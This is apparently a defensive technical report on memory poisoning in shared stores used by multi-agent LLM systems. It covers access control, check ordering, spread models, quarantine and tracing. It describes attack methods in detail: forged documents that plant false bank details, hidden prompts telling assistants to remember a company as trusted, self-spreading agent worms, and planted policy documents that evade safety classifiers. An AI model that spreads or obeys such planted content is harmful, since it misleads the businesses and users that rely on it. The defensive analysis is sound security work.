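For a shared memory store, the reference monitor is the service that handles all reads and writes. Only this service should hold the database password. An agent that has the password and can run commands could write to the database directly, bypassing the service's rules.

The service then has to establish who is writing. It should use the credential sent with the request and ignore any name the agent supplies. Otherwise, agent A could sign the false bank details as agent B. The service should also set the trust label itself and take confirmations directly from employees, so an agent's write request shouldn't have a field for either.

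On every read, the service checks the agent's identity against the entry's scope, which is the set of users and agents allowed to read it. The service records each access in a log that agents cannot edit or switch off.

If the service cannot complete a check, it should refuse the request. MemLineage's judge does the opposite at some settings, so a failed connection can remove an untrusted label. Refusing requests means some invoices go out late, because agent C can't read any account numbers while the permission system is down, but most payments can wait an hour. An operator might still let agents read harmless reference material during an outage.

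The monitor must be small enough to test thoroughly, so it cannot contain a language model, which nobody can test on every entry it might receive. A language model can still advise the monitor by judging entries. If its verdict can lower an entry's trust label but never raise it, an attacker who fools the model gains only what the fixed rules already allowed.

Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) describes an open-source tool that resembles this design. It sits between an agent and its memory store and screens every read and write with a series of detectors and a policy file. It can serve as a reference monitor only if the operator closes every other path to the store. Its detectors also judge content, which is harder to verify than a comparison of identities.

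### How MemClaw enforces scope

Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues tested such rules on MemClaw, a commercial memory service, in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). Three of the five authors work for Caura.ai, which makes MemClaw, and the same group built the test software, so this was not an independent audit. They do report several results that reflect badly on the product.

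MemClaw has three nested levels of scope. A tenant is a customer company, a fleet is a group of agents within it, and the narrowest level is a single agent. The rule for reading is that

entry w appears in a result for agent a only if a may read the full scope of w

so an agent in the right company but the wrong fleet should get nothing. Each agent's key also has a trust level. Level 0 allows only reading, level 1 adds writing within the agent's own fleet, level 2 adds reading from other fleets, and level 3 adds writing to them. When a request arrives, MemClaw's gateway looks up the agent from its key, attaches that identity to the request and removes any identity the agent supplied.

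Margalit and colleagues tested the live service on 30 May 2026. The table shows the main results apart from direct lookup.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Chains of four derived entries traced back to the start | 50 of 50 |
| Facts that agents in the same fleet could find | 117 of 120 |
| Facts that agents in other fleets could find | 0 of 80 |
| Searches that returned an entry outside the agent's scope | 72 of 164 |
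| Contradictions resolved when the store had accepted both entries | 90 of 90 |
| Contradictions resolved in all pairs of entries | 98 of 200 |

Each chain described a technical incident in four entries, from the first observation to the verified fix. The test software followed the links back from the last entry. It reached the first entry every time and found the correct writer at each step, typically taking 0.3 seconds per step. But the test software had itself written each parent's identifier into the new entry, so the result shows only that MemClaw preserves the links it receives. It does not show that MemClaw would detect a link that agent B left out.

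### The lookup that ignored the agent's scope

An agent can get an entry from MemClaw by searching for it or by looking it up by its identifier. In the bulk test of direct lookup, the service returned all 164 entries that were outside the requesting agent's scope. The test used a company-wide key, which is allowed to read everything in the company, so returning these entries was not in itself a violation.

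Margalit and colleagues suspected that the leak would disappear once each agent used its own key. But when they tested this with a level 1 agent, which may read only within its own fleet, it still retrieved another fleet's entry. The gateway had identified the agent correctly, but the code for direct lookup checked only the agent's company and ignored the rest of its identity. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a program that uses its broad access on behalf of someone who lacks that access.

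The service's operators fixed the code the next day. In a new test, level 1 agents got none of the 36 entries they requested from other fleets, while level 2 agents got all 36 of theirs. A refused request now returns "not found", so the agent doesn't learn whether the entry exists.

Search also leaked, returning 72 of the 164 entries it should have withheld. These searches used the company-wide key with the agent's fleet as a filter, so they show that the filter failed but not what an agent's own key would have retrieved. In a separate test, searches from other fleets found nothing in 80 attempts. Margalit and colleagues do not explain the difference, and they report no fix for search. They describe the repair to direct lookup as adding the filter that search already had. Because search often leaked with that filter in place, the repair may not be enough.

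Writes can have the same gap. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says a common mistake is to validate entries only at the public interface, while letting tool outputs, messages between agents and the results of software that merges old memories into the store unchecked. In the payment example, a company might check everything that A submits but forget to check the output of the nightly job that condenses supplier notes.

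The sounder design puts the scope check in one place that every route has to use, such as a database rule that applies to each row. Any export function or new kind of search added later then gets the check automatically. MemClaw's lookup failed because it had its own check, which covered only part of the scope rule.

### Checks in the wrong order

Before MemClaw stores a new entry, a duplicate filter compares the entry's meaning with what is already in the store and rejects it if the match is too close. After storing an entry, MemClaw runs a contradiction detector, which looks for entries that give different values for the same property of the same thing and marks the older one as outdated.

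"The supplier's account number is 1234" and "The supplier's account number is 5678" are nearly the same text, so the duplicate filter may reject the second before the detector can compare the numbers. Margalit and colleagues wrote 200 contradictory pairs to the store, and the filter rejected 206 of the 400 entries. Both entries passed the filter in only 90 pairs, and the detector resolved all 90. The high rejection rate is partly due to the test, which generated many sentences with exactly the same wording, so the filter may reject fewer contradictions in ordinary use.

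The filter's effect on poisoning depends on which entry arrives first. If the store already holds the correct number, the filter may happen to block the false one. If the false number arrived first, the filter may block the correction, and an employee who tries to fix the record gets a message that the entry already exists.

Margalit and colleagues propose running the contradiction detector first when an entry has structured fields, or making the duplicate filter more tolerant of such entries. Either change would let corrections in. But the detector retires the older entry, and a fraudster's entry is usually the newer one, so even a detector that works perfectly could replace the genuine account number with the false one. The service should therefore check the writer's authority before it compares dates. An entry with an external label could mark the existing number as disputed but not replace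 it.

A safer order would be to check the writer's identity and permission first, then whether the new entry contradicts a more trusted one, and then whether it duplicates another entry. The service should finish these checks before agents can read the entry. In MemClaw's strictest write mode, a new entry was searchable within about a second, but the detector took up to about six seconds to mark the older one, so Agent C could read the new number in between.

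The detector also runs only on properties that MemClaw lists as having a single value. In an early version of the test, Margalit and colleagues used a property not on that list, and the service skipped the structured check without warning. A company that relies on such a detector should confirm that account numbers are on the list.

### Dividing the store

Overly broad permissions let harm through even when they are perfectly enforced. If 200 agents can all read and write a single store, one poisoned entry can reach all of them. Dividing the agents into teams of ten, each with its own store, limits the entry's reach to ten agents unless someone passes it on.

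AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* recommends dividing memory by session, user, customer, agent or group, depending on the work. In AWS's own memory product, each entry belongs to a namespace, which works like a folder path. One path might hold a single customer's preferences and another the product information that every support agent needs. The access policy for each agent's role lists the paths the agent may use, so the authorisation layer refuses the request even if a misled agent builds the wrong path. AWS accepts shared namespaces if the sharing is deliberate and access is granted explicitly.

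The company in the payment example could use three partitions. Agent A writes to an intake partition that only B can read. B writes draft supplier records to a second partition. The third holds confirmed payment details, which C can read but neither A nor B can change. Only the service moves an account number from the second partition to the third, after an employee or the bank confirms it. Dividing the store by supplier as well would keep a forged document about one supplier out of the others' records.

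The partitions would not help if B could write to the third area, because B has a legitimate reason to read A's entry and would copy the false number into that area. Letting many agents read a partition is therefore usually safer than letting many write to it. Confidential material also needs limits on reading, as the MAP-Graph test without its permission filter showed.

Permissions also change. Margalit and colleagues mention Collaborative Memory, a 2025 design for a store with several users, which combines access rules that can change with provenance records that nobody can edit. Together, these let the service recheck old entries. For example, if the company withdraws an employee's access to a contract, the service can find the summaries that drew on it and restrict those as well.

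When permissions are too coarse, operators have to grant agents more access than they need. In MemClaw, reassigning an entry from one agent to another requires trust level 3, even within the same fleet. An operator who wants two agents in a fleet to hand over entries must therefore let one of them write to other fleets' memories. Margalit and colleagues recommend separating the two permissions.

### Limits on how fast an agent can write

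A rate limit caps how many entries a writer can add in a given time. It works against attacks that need volume, such as flooding the store with forgeries until they outnumber the genuine records. If each agent normally writes about 200 entries a day, a daily cap of 600 per agent leaves room for busy days and stops an agent from writing 5,000. The cap doesn't stop the false bank details, because they take only one entry.

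The cap should apply to each writer separately. MemClaw allows ten writes a second for a whole company, or 864,000 a day, which is far too many to stop an attack on an ordinary store. One runaway agent could also use up the allowance and block everyone else's entries. A shared cap can damage lineage too. In early runs of the chain test, the test software wrote too fast, so MemClaw rejected entries in the middle of some chains and broke them. AWS suggests an alarm for frequent writes from a single agent, which avoids rejecting legitimate entries during a busy hour.

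### Reputation scores for writers

A service can also score each writer and block those whose score falls too low. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a memory system for a developer's own machine that does this. Consistent entries raise an agent's score, while contradictions, flagged content and sudden bursts of writing lower it by slightly more. An agent whose score falls below 0.3 can no longer write or delete.

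In one test, an agent behaved well for 100 operations and then started inserting false content. Its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249 over the next 100 operations, so the system eventually blocked it. Agents that behaved well throughout ended at about 0.945, and one that was malicious from the start ended at 0.048.

Bhardwaj does not report how much false content got in before the block, but the published numbers allow an estimate. The paper gives two versions of the score. In one, agents start at 1.0 and each contradictory entry subtracts 0.02 / (1 + 0.01n), where n is the number of earlier signals about the agent, so each penalty shrinks as the agent's record grows. In the other, which was used for the test, agents start at 0.667 and the score is the proportion of all evidence so far that is good. The table shows roughly how many bad operations an agent could perform before the block.

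| Version of the score | Malicious from the start | After 100 good operations |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at 1.0 | 42 | 84 |
| Starts at 0.667 | 19 | 77 |

The upper row is based on the assumptions that the score cannot exceed 1.0 and that each bad entry counts only as a contradiction. The lower row is derived from the test scores, assuming that all bad operations count equally. Under either set of assumptions, an agent with a good record could store around 80 false entries before the system stopped it, and a fraudster needs only one.

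This was a synthetic test by a single author, and the agents' behaviour was much tidier than in real traffic. The score also doesn't affect how SuperLocalMemory ranks search results, so entries a blocked agent wrote earlier can still appear in them.

Honest agents may get low scores under such a system. Agent A reads documents from outsiders, so it will pass on more false content than an agent that doesn't, and even a genuine change of bank counts as a contradiction. An attacker could also send forged documents to get A blocked. Scoring the outside sender instead of A would be fairer, if the service can tell senders apart. Either way, the scores are more useful for flagging low-scoring writers' entries for inspection than for deciding which entries to trust.

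### What AWS, OWASP and MITRE recommend

AWS's guidance is for developers who build on its cloud. The OWASP entry on memory poisoning comes from a list of ten agent risks that OWASP (2025) compiled with more than 100 experts. Velida's *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents* quotes the entry's nine countermeasures and compares them with the code of a small health-tracking agent. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers saved memories and earlier messages in a conversation. PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces ATLAS entries, has the text of the matching defense, "Memory Hardening".

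| | AWS | OWASP | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Namespaces, with an authorisation layer that denies the rest | Least privilege; separate sessions, subject areas and customers | Trust boundaries around memory |
| New entries | Validation on every route | Scans before storage; a named source; no automatic return of an agent's own output to trusted memory | Outside authentication and validation of updates |
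| Retrieval and action | Signature check | Ranking by trust; two kinds of evidence for high-impact entries | Check of a memory's meaning before the agent acts |
| Afterwards | Audit trail, alarms and simulated attacks | Expiry of unverified entries, rollback and quarantine | Monitoring and repair |

AWS is the most specific about enforcement and says which component should refuse a request. Its claim that checking signatures on reads catches poisoning attempts is too strong, because A's entry with the false bank details would pass the check.

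OWASP's guidance is the broadest in the table. Its rule against returning an agent's own output to trusted memory is the only item that directly addresses trust laundering. The rule would stop B's summary from counting as trusted merely because B wrote it. If applied strictly, it would exclude every summary from trusted memory, so a company would need a way to confirm the summaries it depends on.

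The ATLAS entry on memory, which PromptRiskDB also reproduces, describes an attacker reaching a database specific to one user through that user's conversations. This fits a personal assistant better than a store that many agents share. A company that worked only from this entry might protect each user's memory and overlook the path from agent A to agent C. AWS's namespaces and OWASP's rules for derived content are the better starting point for a shared store, and ATLAS provides a common vocabulary for describing incidents.

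### What the storage service cannot stop

A storage service can verify that agent A had permission to write an entry and used the proper route, but it can't verify that the supplier has changed banks, as stated in the entry. A store can therefore contain falsehoods even when its rules are well enforced. The other checks depend on the entries' labels, which enforcement makes reliable.

The service also accepts anyone who holds a valid key. If an attacker steals B's key, the service will record the attacker's entries as B's. Keys that expire quickly and work only from B's own machine make theft harder, and narrow permissions limit the damage.

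An attacker may be able to pass an identity check without stealing credentials. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) reports that a growing number of companies hide instructions in the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prompt that asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The request passes the check because it comes from the right user in a genuine session. Recording which link or page supplied the text would help, as would asking the user before saving anything from it.

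The easiest gap to overlook is a store that nobody has listed. Velida's health agent keeps each conversation in its own database partition, but all sessions share a temporary cache of tool results. The cache labels a day's activity data by date alone, so a result from one session could turn up in another. Velida considers this acceptable for a project with one user and recommends adding the session to the label. In a product with many users, the cache would be a shared memory store outside all the access rules.

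Files can also act as memory stores. The MemoryTrap attack on Claude Code changed the agent's memory files and its hooks, which are scripts that run automatically as the agent works. OWASP argues in its account of the attack that such files deserve the same scrutiny as credentials. To look for unlisted stores, a company can check every folder, cache, queue and settings file to see whether an agent can write to it and whether any agent will read it in a later session. If both are true, the company should either put the location behind the storage service or make it read-only for agents.

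## Containing suspect entries before the investigation is finished

Suppose agent B's summary of the forged supplier document has been in the store since 9 March. On 6 April the supplier complains about an unpaid invoice, and an employee starts to doubt the account number. The employee can check the number with a phone call, but it takes longer to find every entry that repeats it, particularly if they blame the wrong agent at first. The company's agents keep reading the summary in the meantime.

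Whether the company can wait for an investigation to finish before restricting a suspect entry depends on how quickly agents read and restate the entry, compared with how long people take to notice a problem, confirm it and act. If agents restate the entry faster than people can investigate it, someone has to restrict it before anyone knows whether it is false.

Software often controls how frequently agents read stored content. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) tested three agent frameworks in which agents reread stored state on a schedule. They identify the schedule as the main limit on how fast harmful content spreads. They infer that a short interval between reads could expose every connected agent within minutes, but they report no timings.

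An investigation's findings can arrive weeks after an incident. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and an outside team's findings came in late August. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* summarises them. Measurements of how long people take to notice a poisoned memory entry are hard to find. Lin and colleagues also see gaps in how researchers have tested prevention, containment and recovery together, so much of the containment advice below is untested reasoning.

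### A simple model of spread

Suppose agents read each copy of an entry r times an hour, and each reading leads an agent to write a derived entry with probability p. One copy then produces rp new copies an hour on average, and each new copy does the same. Starting from one copy, the expected number after t hours is

copies = e^(rpt)

The table uses invented numbers, r = 4 and p = 0.25. Its last column changes one assumption that matters a great deal. It assumes that agents search for the subject four times an hour in total, however many copies exist.

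| Hours before anyone acts | Copies if agents read each copy 4 times an hour | Copies if agents read about the subject 4 times an hour in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 3 | 2 |
| 2 | about 7 | 3 |
| 4 | about 55 | 5 |
| 8 | about 3,000 | 9 |

In the middle column, responding in four hours instead of eight leaves 55 copies to find instead of 3,000. If staff remove copies at a rate c as they appear, the exponent becomes (rp − c)t, so the number of copies keeps growing as long as c is smaller than rp. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) derives a similar condition for agents that chat in pairs, where harmful content keeps spreading if an agent's chance of picking it up in a chat is more than twice its chance of recovering from it.

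A real store would seldom reach 3,000 copies. In a team of only 20 agents, later copies mostly reach agents that have already read an earlier one. Duplicate filters like MemClaw's reject many restatements. Agents also rarely read some entries. If they look up a supplier twice a month, r is about 0.003 an hour.

The last column is probably closer to how most stores behave, because a search returns a fixed number of entries and extra copies compete for the same places. But an entry that spreads slowly is still dangerous, because Agent C needs to read the false account number only once to draft the transfer.

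### Spread in experiments

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured how an attack spreads between personal assistants that have private memories and whose users exchange files. This setup differs from a shared store, but the cycle of reading, remembering and writing is the same. The larger runs had 30 assistants, three of which started with a poisoned file. The attack reached 60% to 80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, and 90% to 100% of those running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

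The attack spread roughly linearly, reaching about one new assistant every two time steps. Assistants that read a file carrying the attack took it up in 69% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. But only 18% to 55% of reads by clean assistants were of such a file. How often assistants came across the content therefore limited the spread, as in the last column of the table.

These results come from an attack that the researchers tuned separately for each model. Tuning took 4,002 development runs for GPT-5.6 Luna, and they gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. The main version also depended on an outside service run by the attacker, so a list of approved hosts would have stopped it.

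*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an actual shared store and found that restating a false claim mattered less than the first copy of it. Six agents read sources and wrote to the store for six rounds, then a separate agent answered questions using only what the store held. When the store contained one false claim and nothing true on the subject, that agent repeated the falsehood in 97% to 99% of 553 tests, depending on the model. One of the models was Claude Opus 5, so the weakness isn't limited to older models.

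Li and colleagues also switched off the agents' own reading of the store and changed nothing else. With Claude Opus 5, the number of claims the agents proposed fell from 8.3 to 2.2 per run, but false claims written to the store barely changed, from 28 to 27 over 60 runs. The agents' restatements had made false claims look better supported without exposing many more readers to them. This makes sense in a store that everyone reads, because every agent can already read the first copy. Copies would matter more in a partitioned store, where a restatement could carry the claim into a part it had not reached.

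Liu tested how much contamination a store can tolerate and reports "no observed safe threshold", which is a weaker claim than that no level is safe. The lowest level Liu tested was 20% biased entries, so the results don't cover a handful of bad entries among thousands. Only the older DeepSeek model showed the effect. With that model, the distance between agents using biased and unbiased stores was 1.2 when 20% of entries were biased and 9.7 when all of them were.

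### Network shape and heavily read entries

Connecting more agents lets a false claim reach more of them, but the effect depends on how the amount of communication changes. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, placed six instances of grok-4.3 in three networks and gave one instance a false claim to pass on.

| Links per agent | Neighbours that adopted the claim at first contact, average | Share of the other five agents eventually misled |
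|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% |

In every network, one in three exposed neighbours adopted the claim, so extra links raised the total only by exposing more agents at once. The eventual reach then levelled off. Niu and colleagues told each agent how reliable its own source and its neighbours' reports were, and the agents followed those figures in all 420 decisions. The experiment therefore confirms how links multiply exposure, but it doesn't measure how readily agents accept false claims in ordinary work.

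In their model, R is roughly the number of agents that one misled agent goes on to mislead early in an outbreak. If every link carries a fixed exposure τ, and an exposed agent adopts the claim with probability q, then R = qτk for a network with k links per agent. With q = 1/3 and τ = 0.12, R is 0.64 at 16 links per agent and 1.20 at 30, so adding links can allow a claim that would have died out to spread widely. In simulations of 32 agents, the chance that at least seven adopted the claim rose from 4.6% to 19.6%. But if each agent has a fixed total exposure b to divide among its recipients, R = qb regardless of the number of links.

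A shared store seems closer to the fixed-total case. If each of n agents reads m entries an hour, and those reads are spread evenly over n writers, each writer's entries are read m times an hour in total, whether the team has ten agents or 200. Cutting off some readers would then slow the spread less than expected, though it would still limit which agents can act on the content.

Readings are rarely spread evenly, though. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compared agents that messaged each other in different arrangements. False claims spread least in a ring, more when all agents were connected to each other, and most in a network with a few heavily connected hubs. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) found that falsehoods from central agents spread faster and further, while those from agents at the edge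 often stayed there.

The same pattern appears in the large runs in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. Of the infected assistants, 53% did not pass the attack on, and the 20% that spread it most caused 69% of transmissions. In one run, a single file directly or indirectly caused 22 of the 30 infections over 41 time steps. An investigator with a retrieval log should therefore sort suspect entries by how often agents have read them recently and restrict the most-read ones first. In the payment example, a quarterly digest that every agent loads is more urgent than B's summary, even though the summary came first.

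### Self-spreading prompts since 2024

Researchers first studied this kind of spread with prompts designed to copy themselves. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes Prompt Infection, a 2024 attack by Lee and Tiwari in which a compromised agent passes copies of a malicious prompt to the agents connected to it. Agent Smith, a 2024 attack by Gu and colleagues, spread through agents that process both images and text and chat in random pairs. According to the paper's title, a single image can compromise a million agents "exponentially fast". Cohen and colleagues built a worm that targets email assistants. These assistants automatically store incoming mail and retrieve it when they write new messages, so the mail archive served as a memory store.

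Later work tested software that people use instead of simulations. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a self-spreading attack on OpenClaw with five models, and it succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. In a further 90 trials, no agent had removed the harmful content by itself after five restarts. The attack spread less far when agents had to pass it on in their own words. Those chains averaged three steps, compared with more than four when agents passed on an unchanged file, though the researchers stopped every chain at five. Rewording is less likely to protect against a false account number, which is short and stays unchanged in a summary.

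Zhang and colleagues also projected, but did not measure, how an infection would spread among 40,000 agents that each contact five others per cycle. Even if operators cleaned half the infected agents in every cycle, 37% to 58% of all agents would remain infected, depending on the model. By the same formula, ending the outbreak would require cleaning more than two thirds of infected agents per cycle with the most resistant model, and about four fifths with the least resistant. The projection assumes that agents mix evenly and that a cleaned agent is as easy to infect as before. The linear growth measured in *Share-Borne AI Virus* suggests that the infection would spread more slowly than projected.

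Cleaning agents one at a time is a weak response if the source of the infection remains available. *Share-Borne AI Virus* found transmission chains that paused for more than 20 time steps, then resumed because an infected file was still in circulation. It also cites an OpenAI report that self-copying prompts emerged during adversarial training of OpenAI's models, with no observed effect outside simulated tools.

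### Containment measures and their costs

A company can restrict what enters the store, what agents read from it, or what they do afterwards. The table compares six measures by what each leaves unprotected.

| Measure | Can agents still make new copies? | Can existing copies still do harm? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release of new entries | Only after release | Only after release | Every new entry arrives late |
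| Release to a few readers first | Only those readers | Only through those readers | Most agents wait, and a few take the risk |
| Quarantine on suspicion | Only from copies nobody has found | Only copies nobody has found | Agents lose true entries |
| Freezing a writer | Yes, other writers can | Yes | The company loses everything that writer produces |
| Read-only mode | Not in the store | Yes | No new notes or corrections |
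| Blocking risky actions | Yes | Only through low-risk uses | Payments and other actions wait |

Delaying an entry's release gives people time to discover a problem, but only if they can discover it without any agent using the entry. Suppose the mail provider identifies the forged document as fraud eight hours after it arrives. In the exponential model, holding the entry for six of those hours leaves two hours of spread and about 7 copies instead of 3,000. If the first sign is instead the supplier's complaint about a missing payment, a six-hour hold delays the spread and the complaint equally. Delays should also differ by subject. Holding a supplier's bank details for two days does little harm when invoices arrive monthly, but a note about a server outage is useless after two days.

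An entry can be released to a few readers first, as software companies try an update on a small share of users. The early readers should be agents that can't move money or send messages outside the company. Any entries they derive from it should also be limited to the trial group, or their summaries could spread the content. However, a false account number causes no visible trouble in an agent that makes no payments. Simulating a payment and comparing it with the bank's records would be a better test than watching the early readers' ordinary work. A record that stays dormant until agents prepare month-end reports could still pass this test.

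Quarantine on suspicion acts on one entry at a time, and its cost depends on how often the suspicion is right. The same level of suspicion should have different consequences for different entries, as a calculation with invented amounts shows. Suppose 7% of flagged entries are poisoned, as in the earlier example of alert volume. If acting on a false account number would cost $20,000, leaving a flagged one in use has an expected loss of 0.07 × 20,000 = $1,400. If withholding a true one costs $50 a day in late payments, quarantine has an expected cost of 0.93 × 50 = $46.50 a day, so a hold is worthwhile for up to 30 days. For a note about a meeting room, where a mistake costs $20 and a hold costs $5 a day, even one day of quarantine costs more than it saves.

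A quarantine can only be as selective as the signal that triggers it. The detector that Leong tested reacted the same way to one memory lookup before an email as to five, so requiring more lookups would not have reduced its false alarms. Requiring independent support for every claim can also keep out most true claims. In Li and colleagues' tests, rules that required two independent sources admitted 12% to 31% of false claims but only 5% to 13% of true ones. A rule based on the type of source did better, admitting 12% to 16% of false claims and 13% to 48% of true ones. But when a reworded copy of a false claim was labelled as an official register document, that rule admitted it often enough that the answering agent repeated it in 70% of cases.

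An agent may at least fail safely when an entry is missing. In all 1,551 of Li and colleagues' tests where the store had accepted nothing, the answering agent declined to answer. If agent C behaves the same way, quarantining the account number will lead it to ask an employee rather than guess, and the payment will be late.

Quarantine also has to cover copies. The service should hold the suspect entry and every derived entry that repeats the doubtful value, and mark the remaining descendants for inspection. Holding all descendants would make much of the store unavailable if it uses whole-session summaries. Agents with open sessions may still have the entry in their prompts after the service hides it, so an operator also has to restart those sessions.

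Freezing a writer makes most sense when someone has stolen its key or it is producing bad entries faster than anyone can review them. In the payment example, freezing A would stop the company from processing any supplier's documents, and B's copy would still be in use. The service could instead accept A's entries but send them straight to quarantine, which preserves the work until someone approves it.

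Read-only mode immediately stops the copying in a store, which makes it useful when nobody knows which entries are affected. But C can still read the false number and pay. Zha and Wang found a similar gap in tests on one framework. When they disabled file writes, the harmful content no longer persisted, but agents could still pass it on in messages. When they disabled messaging, it persisted but did not spread. Disabling both stopped the attack but also prevented the agents from doing their normal work. Investigators need to keep their own write access in read-only mode, or they can't correct the store.

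Blocking only risky actions leaves agents the most freedom. Zha and Wang's defense lets an agent read suspect content only if the agent first gives up the ability to take high-risk actions. They count writing to trusted or shared memory as high-risk, along with running commands and sending messages, so the rule prevents new copies of the content as well as immediate harm. The defense blocked every attack they tried on one framework. They say normal work continued but publish no figures, so it is unclear how much the rule disrupts that work.

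The company could start by blocking payments that depend on the suspect account number and stopping agents from writing new shared entries based on it. Agents could keep using the supplier's address and contract terms while an employee makes the phone call. If the search then turned up copies in several partitions, or copies without a usable parent link, a short period of read-only mode would be justified. The operator should decide these steps in advance, including who may freeze a store, because working that out during an incident further delays the response.

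### When an attacker triggers the quarantine

Quarantining entries on suspicion lets an attacker hide true ones. The fraudster could send several notices claiming that the supplier's real account number is out of date, or report a genuine fraud warning as spam. If the service hides whatever someone reports, the attacker can do this without getting a false entry past the write-time checks.

A quarantine that removed only the true claim could be worse than no quarantine, because it would remove the answering agent's best protection against the false one. Li and colleagues found that when a true claim stood beside a single false one, the agent gave only the false value in 15% of 160 tests and both values in another 46. Without the true claim, it gave the false value nearly every time. This comparison comes from one type of scenario, in which an authoritative confirmation arrived later. The protection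 also weakened as false claims accumulated, and with three or more beside the true one, the agent gave only the false value in 42% of tests. Still, the comparison is a good reason for the service to treat conflicting entries together, either holding both or showing both as disputed.

Partial restriction reduces what the attacker gains. An untrusted report could stop agents from using an established account number for payments for a day, but they could still read the number and see that someone had disputed it. The fraudster would gain only a delay, which is worth much less than a diverted transfer. *INFA-Guard* (2026), a defense for groups of agents that message each other, makes a similar distinction. It replaces agents it identifies as attackers, but keeps agents that were merely misled and corrects their replies.

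An attacker may still want to cause a delay. Someone who disputes the account numbers of 500 suppliers could stop most of a company's payments. The service can limit this by capping how many trusted entries one source may restrict, and by sending any further reports to a person instead of acting on them automatically. It should count senders that share an origin as one source.

Anyone who depends on a restricted entry needs a way to appeal. The service should notify the entry's writer and owner, give the reason for the hold and let them submit evidence from an independent source. Someone other than the person who imposed the hold should decide the appeal. An agent may file an appeal, but its own statement that the entry is correct shouldn't count as independent evidence. Urgent appeals, such as those about a fraud warning or a payment due that day, should go first.

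Time limits on holds keep a false alarm from becoming a permanent deletion, but what happens at the deadline should depend on whether the entry was confirmed before the hold. An account number that the bank confirmed last year can return to use if nobody has found evidence against it after, say, three days, and a new hold should require new evidence. An unconfirmed number from an outside document should stay out of use until someone confirms it. Otherwise, a fraudster could wait for the investigation to run out of time.

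## Tracing, removing and repairing poisoned entries

Restricting agent B's summary gives the company time, but the false account number stays in the store until someone traces it and removes every copy. Tracing can fail at the first step because an investigator who sees agent C pay the wrong account may conclude that C's model is faulty, retrain it, and leave the entry in the store.

### When the model gets the blame

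Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) study this mistake in *The Misattribution Gap*. They built a system of three agents that write company reports from a shared store, under rules that forbid details such as customer numbers. An attacker uploads one document, written like a compliance policy, that calls for those details. The store keeps no record of who supplied it, so it has the same standing as the 90 genuine documents there. In later sessions, the agents retrieve it, treat it as company policy and follow it. The software also saves their reports in the store, where the agents can read them in the next session.

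Of 70 such documents, 65 changed what the agents wrote and got past two safety classifiers at every stage. One of the classifiers was trained specifically on memory poisoning.

Ahad and colleagues then ran three automated methods for diagnosing agent failures on the records of 64 failures. One method attributed all 64 to the model, another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory, and the third classified every case as ambiguous. The paper's claim that "the attribution system" confidently blamed the model in all 64 cases is therefore true of only one of the three methods. The failures also came from the researchers' own experiments, so we can't use them to estimate how often companies make this mistake.

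The paper offers a proof that no audit of the model can distinguish a poisoned store from a misaligned model, because either could produce the same logs. The proof is reasonable for an audit that ignores memory, but it assumes that the text of the retrieved document shows no sign of poisoning. In 59 of the 65 cases, the agent's reasoning cited the planted document as its authority. An investigator who reads what the agent retrieved, or reruns the task with an empty store, has a good chance of finding the cause.

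### Tests of provenance, influence and cause

Ahad and colleagues propose three defenses. The first labels every uploaded document as external and, at retrieval, deletes phrases in it that tell agents which fields to include. It blocked 107 of 110 attacks in one experiment. In another, it blocked all 24 attacks on financial reports but, with two of the models, only 1 of 16 on medical reports. The labels were still in place in those failures, but the models had apparently learned from earlier reports to include patient identifiers. Ahad and colleagues acknowledge that a summary of an external document gets an internal label, so this defense would miss B's summary.

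The second looks for entries with unusually wide influence, which searches return for very different questions. It scores each entry by averaging over pairs of query types, counting the distance in meaning between the two queries if both return the entry and zero otherwise. Poisoned documents scored between 1.48 and 1.54 and ordinary ones scored 0, but the test covered only 18 poisoned and 8 ordinary documents. The published formula can't exceed 1.5 for three queries, so the researchers must have calculated the scores in some other way. A genuine company-wide policy might score as high as a poisoned entry. The false account number would score close to zero, because agents look it up only when they deal with that supplier.

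The third is a counterfactual test, which removes an entry and checks whether the harm stops. It works like this:

1. Run the task three times with the full store. If the harm doesn't recur in at least two runs, stop, because there is nothing stable to explain.
2. Sort the entries by how often agents retrieve them.
3. Remove the first entry, run the task three times, and put the entry back if the harm continues.
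4. Repeat with the next entry until a removal stops the harm.

This identified the right entry in 21 of the 24 attack scenarios where the harm recurred, and it flagged no entries in 14 harmless scenarios. With so few harmless scenarios, the true false positive rate could be around 20%. These results come from the sixth version of the experiment, which traced 84% of all 25 attacks. The five earlier versions traced 76% to 84%, so the adjustments between versions don't seem to have produced the result.

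In the three missed cases, the model kept producing patient identifiers after the document was gone. Ahad and colleagues attribute this to clinical vocabulary in the model's accumulated context. This may mean that reports written under a false policy can sustain the behaviour without the policy.

### Counterfactual testing in practice

The test is practical if the company knows which entries C received. With five entries in C's prompt, it takes at most 18 runs. Without a retrieval log, the investigator might have to try thousands of entries, at three runs each. The runs should use a copy of the store and a simulated bank, because a run on the live systems could send the fraudster more money.

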